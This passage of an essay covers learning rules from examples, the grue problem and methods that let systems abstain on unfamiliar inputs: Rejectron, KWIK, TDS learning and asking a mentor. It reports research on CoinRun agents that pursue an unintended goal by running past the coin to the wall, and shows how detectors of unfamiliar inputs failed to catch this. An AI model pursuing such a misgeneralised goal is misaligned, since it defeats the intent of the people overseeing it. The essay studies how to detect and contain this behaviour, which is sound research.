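Suppose "INV-2025-0173-R" arrives and the surviving programs disagree about whether to return "0173-R" or "0173". The user has never seen a suffix, but her purpose may still determine the answer. If she matches these numbers against a ledger that has no suffixes, she needs "0173" and would say so if asked. But if she only wants a short label for a folder, either might do, or she might have to decide whether refunds belong in the same folder as the original invoices, which she has never considered.

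In the second case, f has no value at x, so the equation h(x) = f(x) is neither true nor false, and a program has no correct answer to match. A larger random sample of last year's invoices would not help, nor would a better learning method. The user can still answer the question, but she would be deciding what the rule is, not reporting an existing rule as she would in the first case. She might decide differently on another day, or if someone mentioned refunds first.

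This affects the methods that ask a user or a language model about disputed rows. Gulwani's software highlights the cell, so the user at least learns that she has a decision to make. SYNTRA instead uses a language model to pick the more plausible output, without showing her that there was a decision. The model's pick can be right if the examples merely left out a fact, but if she has not decided, it is at best a guess at what she would decide.

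Scientific systems have fewer undecided cases as long as they predict measurable quantities, which is a reason to restrict them to such predictions. Undecided cases return once the system proposes designs. An engineer who asked for a bright protein may get one that is bright but poisons the cell. If all her examples were harmless, she never had to say how much brightness would make up for a little toxicity, and she may not know. An unusual transit design might close a district to cars at night. The more original a design is, the more likely its users are to face a question they have never considered.

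Even mathematicians often leave trivial exceptions out of a problem because everyone understands them. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a collection of problems that researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere have translated into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. One problem, from Paul Erdős, asks whether a certain kind of number appears infinitely often among the values of a function. Several attempts to translate it showed that the question needed extra conditions, for example that a number k in it is greater than 3 and not a power of two. A Lean statement has to spell out such conditions, so someone had to decide exactly what the question was.

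### Checking the output instead

A builder who cannot bound the inputs may be able to check the outputs instead. If she can, her trust in an answer does not depend on how the system generalises.

Mathematics is the clearest case. A polytope is a shape with flat sides in any number of dimensions, and its diameter is the smallest number of edges that is always enough to get from any corner to any other. In *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, Kalai (2026) defines Δ(d, n) as the largest diameter of any polytope with d dimensions and n sides. The polynomial Hirsch conjecture held that Δ(d, n) never exceeds some fixed polynomial in d and n. On 24 November 2026, OpenAI released a disproof that an internal AI model had produced.

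In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, the mathematician Sophie Huiberts accepts a model's result without having looked at the proof, because it came with a Lean certificate. She recalls that specialists had been divided and that most would not have bet either way, so nobody could have judged the answer by whether it looked right. Nobody could have tried it out either, since the smallest polytope in the construction has about 10^(10^19) dimensions. Few inputs could be further from the examples. But whether the model reasons in a grue-like way about other problems makes no difference here, because Lean would accept the same proof from any source.

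However, the checker worked from a formal statement, and examples could not have replaced it. Any finite list of polytopes and their diameters fits the conjecture, because some polynomial exceeds every number on the list, but it also fits the conjecture's negation. *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint* (Faisal, 2026) notes that OpenAI's instructions to the model are not public. But someone or something had to write the claim out in full for Lean to certify it.

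A builder who writes a formal statement, like any written requirement, is no longer specifying the task by examples alone. This brings a different risk, because she may write down something other than what she meant. *Lean Atlas* (2026) points out that Lean guarantees the logic of a proof but not that the proposition expresses the intended mathematics. Common mistakes include leaving out an assumption, using a wrong definition and confusing "for all" with "there exists". Contributors to *Formal Conjectures* have corrected 291 faulty statements in a collection of 7,559.

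They find many of these faults by letting automated provers attack the statements. If a prover quickly settles a famous open problem, the translation is probably wrong. They also write small test statements, more than two thousand so far, to check that a new definition behaves as expected where the answer is known. Examples are much more useful in this role because someone has already written the rule down, so the examples only have to help catch mistakes in it rather than single it out from all the rules that fit.

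Outside mathematics, an experiment can serve as the check. An engineer who makes a designed protein and measures its brightness does not have to trust the prediction. If each design independently has a one in ten chance of working, and she tests twenty, she has an 88 percent chance of finding at least one that works. A rule that is wrong nine times in ten may therefore be very valuable in a laboratory, though it would be unacceptable in accounting. *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* reports that AlphaFold2's protein models gave less accurate ligand positions than experimental structures in retrospective tests, yet led researchers to about as many new ligands, of similar quality.

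This works when checking an answer takes much less work than finding it some other way, and when a failed design does no harm before the check. Fannjiang and colleagues note that laboratory tests of proteins are typically costly, which is why engineers want to trust the predictions. Checking usually saves no work with invoices, because the clerk has to read the invoice number and work out the answer himself.

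The check has to rest on something other than examples, such as a proof, a measurement or a written requirement. Training a second program on examples to do the checking could save work, but many rules would fit its examples too, and a search for designs that pass would favour those it wrongly accepts.

For the transit system, the engineers could write a rule that no two trains may occupy the same stretch of track at once, and a computer could check the whole timetable against it. They could also write checkable rules for the budget and the width of the tunnels. But they could not write down everything that makes a network good to live with, and they cannot build the city's railway twenty times to see which version works.

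## Can the system recognise an unfamiliar input and stop?

A builder who can neither limit the inputs in advance nor check the outputs afterwards can still let the system accept every input but answer only some. When the system abstains, it passes the input to a person or a safe default. Her input gate already does this, but only for the kinds of input she thought of when she wrote it. A system that recognised unfamiliar inputs by itself might catch the others.

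### Answering only when all survivors agree

The simplest method is to run every surviving program on each new input and answer only if they all give the same output. Gulwani's add-in uses much the same method to highlight spreadsheet cells, but the method also works without a list of the inputs. The table shows the results for candidates A, B and C, and then with a fourth candidate added, the program that reverses digits after 2024.

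| Input | A, B and C | A, B, C and the reversing program |
|---|---|---|
| INV-2026-0173 | Answers 0173 | Refuses |
| INV-2026-3003 | Answers 3003 | Answers 3003 |
| INV-2026-10000 | Refuses | Refuses |
| INV-2026-0173-R | Refuses | Refuses |

If the intended rule is among the surviving programs, every answer is right, because the system answers only when all of them agree. A grue-like rule that also survives can make the system refuse an input, but it can't make it give a wrong answer. This holds wherever the inputs come from. Even if all the examples come from the 2024 folder and refunds rise from one invoice in two hundred to one in five, no output will be wrong.

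Extra candidate programs can cause many refusals. Adding the reversing program makes the system refuse every four-digit invoice number from 2025 on that isn't a palindrome, which is 99 percent of them. If every function is a candidate, the system refuses everything that was not an example. The builder therefore still needs a limited list of programs, but a list that is too long now takes up her clerk's time instead of producing wrong outputs.

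A list that lacks the intended rule is more dangerous. The programs can all agree on a wrong output, as with the invoice that a clerk renumbered by hand, and the system will then give that output. The builder could add a version of C that makes an exception for that invoice. But if she doesn't know which invoice is the exception, she has to add such a version for every number, and the system will refuse every invoice that was not an example.

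Fair sampling still helps, by reducing refusals. Suppose each candidate rule says "yes, this invoice needs a second signature" if the total is above some threshold, and "no" otherwise. If the largest invoice marked "no" is for £800 and the smallest marked "yes" is for £1,200, the rules that fit the examples disagree only about totals between the two. Now suppose a new invoice comes from the same source as n examples. It can fall in the gap between the examples marked "no" and those marked "yes" only if it is the largest "no" or the smallest "yes" of all n + 1 invoices, and the chance of that is at most 2/(n + 1). That is about 10 percent with 20 examples and 1 percent with 199. If the fair-sample assumption is false, the clerk may get more work, but the outputs are still right as long as the intended rule has this form.

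### The price of never being wrong

Li, Littman and Walsh, in *Knows What It Knows*, turned this idea into a formal framework. Inputs arrive one at a time, in any order. For each one, the learner must either give an accurate output or return "I don't know", in which case it sees the right output. It can return "I don't know" only a limited number of times. They designed the framework for settings where a learner's actions affect which examples it sees next, as when a program steering a car drifts towards the kerb.

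A learner with a finite list of candidate programs meets these conditions if it answers only when all the remaining candidates agree. After each refusal it sees the right output, which eliminates at least one program, so a list of |H| programs allows at most |H| − 1 refusals. That limit is two for A, B and C, and about a billion for the programs of 30 bits.

A learner that is allowed to make mistakes does far better in the worst case than one that must never be wrong. On a yes-or-no question, it can follow the majority of the surviving programs, so that each mistake eliminates at least half of them, and a billion programs allow at most 30 mistakes. If invoices between £800 and £1,200 arrive in the worst order, rising by a penny each time, a learner that must never be wrong can refuse 39,999 of them, while a learner that follows the majority makes at most 15 mistakes.

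Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues point out in *Beyond Perturbations* (2020) that even intervals on a line are impossible to learn when the sequence of inputs is arbitrary. They also cite Jyrki Kivinen's 1990 result that a learner that must make no errors and few refusals can need exponentially many examples to learn rectangles, even when the examples and the later inputs come from the same uniform distribution.

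The framework also requires the truth to be among the candidates. Szita and Szepesvári (2011), in *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning*, call this a major limitation and study a version that relaxes it. With the renumbered invoice, the learner would not discover the problem, because it sees the right output only after a refusal and it never refuses that invoice. The builder would also have to check a random sample of the invoices the learner answered.

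### Learning from inputs without answers

Goldwasser and colleagues tolerate a few errors and use a batch of deployment inputs without their right outputs, which a builder often has. Let P be the source of the examples and Q the source of the deployment inputs, where Q can be anything. The learner receives n examples from P with their outputs and n inputs from Q without them. It returns a yes-or-no rule h and a set S of inputs it will answer.

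In PQ learning, as they call it, the following must hold with probability at least 1 − δ:

Pr[x ∉ S] + Pr[z ∈ S and h(z) ≠ f(z)] ≤ ε, where x comes from P and z from Q.

The first term is the share of familiar inputs that the system refuses, and the second is the share of deployment inputs that it answers wrongly. There is no fixed limit on how many deployment inputs it may refuse, because refusing them all may be right if Q is nothing like P.

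Their algorithm, Rejectron, has four steps:

1. Find a rule h in the chosen class that fits all the examples, and let S contain every possible input.
2. Among the other rules that fit all the examples, find the one that disagrees with h on the most deployment inputs still in S.
3. If they disagree on more than a share ε of the deployment inputs, remove from S every input on which they disagree, and return to step 2.
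4. Otherwise stop. Answer h(x) for any x in S and refuse everything else.

If the intended rule f is in the class, the system gives wrong answers on at most a share ε of the batch. Since f fits all the examples, it is one of the rules that step 2 considers. If h were wrong on more than a share ε, f would disagree with it that often, and the algorithm would not have stopped.

The system also refuses few familiar inputs. Each round removes more than a share ε of the batch, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds, and no round removes any of the examples. If the class has finite VC dimension, a set that is built in so few rounds and keeps every example is unlikely to exclude many new inputs from the same source.

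To apply these steps to the invoice programs, suppose the builder has installed Program A and set ε at 1 percent. Program C fits all the examples but disagrees with A on refunds. If one deployment invoice in five is a refund, the two programs disagree on 20 percent of the batch, so the system refuses refunds. If one in two hundred is a refund, they disagree on only 0.5 percent, which is below ε, so the system doesn't refuse refunds and A continues to misread them. If the reversing program is also a candidate, Rejectron refuses about 99 percent of invoices from 2025, as the simpler method does.

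### Why the batch is needed

Suppose the rule has the form "yes if the total is between S and T", and all twenty examples are "no". Any new total could lie in a narrow "yes" range that contains no example, so a system that answers only when all the surviving rules agree refuses every new total. The true "yes" range must lie within a single gap between neighbouring examples, counting the regions below the smallest and above the largest as gaps. If the system instead looks at the whole batch, refuses the deployment invoices in every gap that contains more than k of them, and answers "no" to the rest, it makes at most k mistakes on the batch.

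Checking inputs as a batch also exposes those that look normal one at a time but are suspicious as a group. Every practical classifier makes some mistakes, and an opponent who finds an input it gets wrong can submit that input repeatedly. Suspicious groups can also appear without an opponent. Goldwasser and colleagues mention a system trained on lung scans from before 2019, which might suddenly receive many similar scans from patients with COVID-19.

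They tested this on handwriting. They trained classifiers on eight lower-case letters, then built two sets of test images, each half ordinary and half unusual. The unusual images in the first set were capitals. For the second set, they took eight misread letters, one of each kind, and copied each 3,000 times with tiny changes to a single pixel. SelectiveNet, at the time one of the best classifiers that can abstain, was wrong on 0.8 percent of the first set and 77 percent of the second. A very simple version of their own method learns to tell the training images from the test images and refuses the most distinctive test images. It made few errors on either set. Most of the images it refused were capitals or copied letters, and it refused few of the ordinary ones.

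A builder who processes invoices monthly can wait for the full batch before the system answers any of them. A driverless car cannot collect a thousand road scenes before deciding about the first, but its owners could review the scenes each night. The method can then still show which past answers deserve a second look.

### What Rejectron costs

Without a distribution shift, a learner's error falls roughly in proportion to d/n, where d is the VC dimension of the class and n is the number of examples. Rejectron's errors and refusals fall more slowly, in proportion to √(d/n), because allowing an error rate of ε can take up to 1/ε rounds, and each round may add about d/n to the refusal rate, for a total of about d/(nε). Allowing fewer errors therefore means more refusals, and the two balance when ε is about √(d/n).

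Ignoring constants and logarithms, a target of 1 percent takes 100 examples for each unit of VC dimension without a shift and 10,000 with one. With constants and logarithms included, the builder needs about 1.2 million examples for threshold rules, which have a VC dimension of 1, to be 95 percent sure that the system refuses at most 1 percent of familiar inputs and answers at most 2 percent of deployment inputs wrongly. Formulas of this kind are usually pessimistic, but Goldwasser and colleagues prove that for some classes no learner can improve on the square-root rate, even with unlimited deployment inputs.

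The limit on refusals in deployment depends on how much the inputs shift. The refusal rate in deployment is at most the rate for familiar inputs plus the total variation distance between the two input sources, P and Q. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any set of inputs. If refunds rise from 0.5 to 20 percent of inputs and nothing else changes, the distance is 19.5 percent, so a system that refuses 1 percent of familiar inputs will refuse at most 20.5 percent in deployment. If the two sources have no inputs in common, the distance is 100 percent and the limit allows the system to refuse every input.

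The guarantee also assumes that the intended rule stays the same. Goldwasser and colleagues think this is reasonable for a detector of illegal images, since American law defines them by their content alone, but they add that the law could change. If the user stops wanting leading zeros, Rejectron detects nothing unusual in the new invoices and keeps giving the old answers.

It also helps a lot if some rule in the class is exactly right. If the builder knows only that some rule errs on at most 1 percent of inputs from each source, no learner can guarantee that both errors and refusals stay below about 3.5 percent.

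### Accepting or rejecting a whole deployment

A hospital may want to decide whether to install a sepsis model at all before deciding which patients it should score. In 2024 Adam Klivans and two colleagues introduced a framework for this kind of decision, called testable learning with distribution shift, or TDS learning. The learner again receives examples with outputs and deployment inputs without them. It must either reject the deployment or accept it and supply a rule with low error in deployment. If the examples and deployment inputs come from the same source, it must accept with high probability, which rules out a learner that always rejects.

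*Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) extends the framework to neural networks that output numbers. Its methods place no conditions on the deployment inputs, but they need well-behaved training inputs and some limit on how extreme the outputs can be.

A learner that can refuse single inputs can also judge a whole deployment, for instance by rejecting it when there are too many refusals. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026) proved a converse. Without assumptions about the source of either the training or the deployment data, any efficient TDS learner, which judges whole deployments, can be turned into an efficient PQ learner, which refuses single inputs. This is surprising because a verdict on ten thousand patients does not identify the unusual ones.

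Their proof uses the rejections themselves. Suppose a TDS learner usually accepts a batch of m training inputs and rejects a batch of m deployment inputs. If someone replaces the training inputs with deployment inputs one at a time, some single replacement must change the chance of rejection by at least about 1/m. This gives a test that is slightly better than chance at telling which source one input came from. Applying such tests repeatedly divides the inputs into regions of three kinds:

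- In regions that the TDS learner accepts, the system uses the learner's rule.
- In regions that contain almost only deployment inputs, it refuses.
- In regions that contain almost only training inputs, it can give any answer, because few deployment inputs fall there.

The result also implies that, without assumptions about the training inputs, TDS learning is computationally hard for some very simple classes, because PQ learning was already known to be hard for them. One such class is halfspaces, rules that add up weighted features and answer "yes" if the total passes a threshold. An efficient way to learn halfspaces under a shift would also give an efficient way to learn logical formulas made of "or"s of "and"s from random examples, a long-standing problem that had no known efficient solution when the paper appeared.

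Klivans and colleagues showed that a learner can avoid this problem if it can choose inputs and ask for their outputs before deployment. It can then learn halfspaces efficiently and refuse unfamiliar inputs one by one, whatever the two sources are and even when nobody has a list of the deployment inputs. This method suits someone who specifies a task by examples.

### Which error is achievable

*Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) gives more exact guarantees for cases where no candidate is perfect. Its algorithm searches for patterns that are much more common among deployment inputs than among training inputs that receive the same answer, and refuses the inputs that show them. It repeats this until no such pattern remains. The algorithm is much faster than earlier methods when the training inputs are of a known and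 convenient kind.

Their error limit rises as the system is allowed to refuse fewer familiar inputs. Let η be the largest share of familiar inputs that the system may refuse. In the limit, any errors that the best rules make on the training examples are multiplied by 1/η. Suppose one rule is the best available and errs on 0.1 percent of inputs from each source. The limit on wrong answers in deployment is then about 4.1 percent if η is 5 percent, and about 1.1 percent if η is 20 percent.

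Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, asks what error limit a TDS learner should guarantee when it accepts. The usual limit is λ + opt, plus a small allowance. Here λ is the lowest sum of training and deployment errors for any one rule, as in Ben-David and colleagues' theorem, and opt is the lowest training error. This limit is weak when there is no shift. If the best rule errs on 1 percent of inputs, λ is 2 percent and the limit is 3 percent, although ordinary learning theory guarantees an error close to 1 percent.

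Stavropoulos removes the opt term with a different requirement. For every rule f in the class, the learned rule must disagree with f on deployment inputs at a rate no higher than about f's error rate on the training examples. Now let f be the rule that achieves λ. In deployment, the learned rule can be wrong only where it disagrees with f or where f is wrong. The disagreement rate is at most about f's training error, and f's training and deployment errors sum to λ, so the learned rule's deployment error is at most about λ.

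The learner can check this requirement without any outputs from deployment, but it cannot check λ, which is also part of the limit. It may therefore accept the new year's invoices and still misread every one with a leading zero.

### Asking a mentor

These guarantees all allow some wrong answers, which may be unacceptable when one mistake does irreparable harm. A system that is 99.9 percent safe at each of a thousand steps has only a 37 percent chance of completing them all safely.

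In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study a system that can ask a mentor what to do at any step. They want the system's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe to approach the mentor's, and the share of steps on which it asks to fall towards zero, so that the mentor doesn't end up doing the task.

In general, no method can both ask the mentor rarely and avoid catastrophe. Plaut and colleagues show this by dividing the possible inputs into many small sections and fixing the safe action in each independently, so the mentor's answer in one section gives no information about any other. A system that asks rarely must guess in most sections, and over time it is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even though the mentor never would. The proof works even when every input is drawn independently from one fixed distribution. These mentors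 resemble grue-like rules that can switch any number of times, and both classes have infinite VC dimension.

If the builder knows that the mentor's policy belongs to a class of finite VC dimension, and no small group of inputs is too likely to turn up, an algorithm can achieve both goals. It gives each candidate policy a weight and lowers that weight when the policy contradicts the mentor. It occasionally asks the mentor at random to keep the weights accurate. Before acting, it looks for an earlier input, within a set distance of the current one, for which the mentor chose the action it is about to take. If it finds none, it asks the mentor.

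The number of questions depends heavily on how many numbers describe each input. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the limit over a million steps is about 100,000 questions if one number describes each input and about 720,000 if ten do. With ten, the limit on the added risk of catastrophe is still around one half after a million steps, so the result mainly proves that such learning is possible.

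Its main assumption, which Plaut and colleagues call local generalization, is that if the system copies what the mentor would do for a nearby input, the added risk is at most some constant times the distance between the two inputs. This seems reasonable for a small change in the position of a robot's arm, but less so for text, where a two-character suffix can turn a payment into a refund. Plaut and colleagues reply that the system can use any numerical description of the inputs that makes the assumption true, rather than the raw text, and needn't know which description that is. But the distances still have to be measured somehow, and they suggest using a detector of unfamiliar inputs.

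### Detectors that missed the coin

Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tested existing detectors of unfamiliar inputs on the CoinRun agents that run past the coin to the right-hand wall. A second agent, trained with the coin in random places, acted as the mentor. Every detector did better than never asking the mentor for help, but the important comparison is with asking equally often at random.

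Five of the methods had the agent ask for help when its action probabilities showed uncertainty. It mostly asked after it had passed the coin and reached the wall, and these methods did worse than asking at random. Two others used Deep SVDD, a neural network that learns what normal data look like and scores new data by how much they differ. The better of these two did about as well as asking at random.

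To find out what a good detector would do, Trinh and colleagues trained two on the same levels used for the test, which is impossible in a real deployment. The one given the screen image asked for help on 11.4 percent of steps with the coin in view and never without it. The other was given only the agent's internal representation of the screen, and it asked more often when the coin was absent (13.4 percent of steps) than when it was present (6.1 percent). It had learned to ask near ledges instead. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent does not represent the coin at all. In training, the agent could win every level by heading for the wall, so it didn't need to track the coin, and a detector that reads the agent's internal state cannot detect that the coin has moved.

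Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* reports newer tests by Pavel Czempin and colleagues in which the mentor takes over for the rest of the level once the agent asks for help. Deep SVDD and a method that compares several networks did no better than handing the mentor a random selection of levels at the start. Of the two best methods, one asked for help whenever even the agent's most likely action had a low probability, and the other asked with the same small probability at every step, whatever was on the screen.

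That second method works as a loose time limit. If the agent asks for help with a probability of 0.5 percent at each step, it will have asked by step 100 in 39 percent of levels and by step 500 in 92 percent. An agent that runs into the coin by luck usually finishes before it asks, while one stuck at the wall eventually gets help. Plaut points out that this works only because standing at the wall does no harm in CoinRun. If the unintended goal were dangerous, help would often arrive too late. He describes all the methods as moderately successful at best.

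### Limits on any detector

The failure in CoinRun might only mean that the detectors were poor, but detection also has general limits. Fang (2024) proves in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* that in some settings no method can learn to detect test inputs of kinds absent from training. Fang notes that some of these settings may not arise in practice, and gives conditions under which detection is learnable.

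If an input could have come from either source, no detector can always tell which. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) shows that detection can be unlearnable even when the two sources share no inputs. It also extends the no-free-lunch theorem to detectors. The drawer of thirty invoices shows why this is plausible. A detector that has seen twenty familiar invoices must mark each of the other ten as familiar or unfamiliar, and all 1,024 ways of doing so fit what it has seen. The detector is in one respect worse off than the clerk, because all its examples have the same label.

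Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would not determine what the system should do next. Plaut imagines a robot that has learned to make coffee on uncluttered worktops and then encounters one with a vase on it. Its training leaves open whether breaking the vase would be good, bad or neutral, so even if the robot notices that the vase is new, it has to ask somebody whether the vase matters.

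### Familiar in what respect?

Nelson Goodman raised a difficulty for this approach in his early 1970s essay "Seven Strictures on Similarity". He argued that calling two things similar means nothing until we specify the respects in which we are comparing them. Any two things share some properties and differ in others, and which ones count depends on who is comparing them and why. At an airport baggage check, an onlooker may group suitcases by shape and colour, the pilot by weight, and a passenger by owner.

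Goodman argues that we can't explain our inductive habits by saying that we expect the future to resemble the past, since whatever happens will resemble the past in some respect. If emeralds first examined after time t are blue, they will resemble the earlier green ones in being grue.

"Unfamiliar" means "not similar enough to the examples", so the examples leave its meaning open, just as they leave the task open. Suppose the examples include "INV-2024-0173", and the system then receives "INV-2026-0173" and a refund, "INV-2024-0173-R". The 2026 invoice is closer to the example if we count changed characters, because it changes one and the refund adds two, but the refund is closer if we compare years first. The examples don't favour either way of measuring. The system should refuse the refund if Program A is running, but the 2026 invoice if the company changed its numbering that year.

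Every method of abstention relies on something other than the examples to determine which differences between inputs matter. Rejectron relies on the builder's class of rules, refusing an input only if two rules in the class disagree about it. The method of Plaut and colleagues relies on a measure of distance between inputs. A detector that uses an agent's internal state is limited to the information that training happened to preserve there, which in CoinRun did not include the coin.

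So the grue problem now arises in the detector, but it is milder there because a detector can err towards caution. When two rules disagree, a program that must answer has to follow one of them, and its output is wrong if it follows the grue-like one. A detector can instead measure familiarity by both changed characters and years, and refuse any invoice that is unfamiliar by either measure. The builder doesn't have to know which measure matters, as long as she has included it.

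She can also decide how cautious to be. If a refusal costs £2 of the clerk's time and a misread refund costs £200, refusing is worthwhile whenever the chance of an error is above 1 percent. A defender of grue who wanted the same protection and a cautious English speaker who took grue seriously might expect different colours from emeralds first examined after t, but both would have to refuse to predict the colour until somebody had looked at a few.

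Every new input is unfamiliar in some respect, if only its date, so a system that checked every respect would refuse every new input. Even ten independent detectors that each refuse 5 percent of ordinary invoices would together refuse about 40 percent of them. The builder therefore has to leave some respects unchecked, and no detector will warn her if one of those turns out to matter. She also needs a safe way to handle refusals. An invoice can wait for the clerk, but Waymo's cars blocked traffic in San Francisco while they waited for someone to confirm that they could cross.
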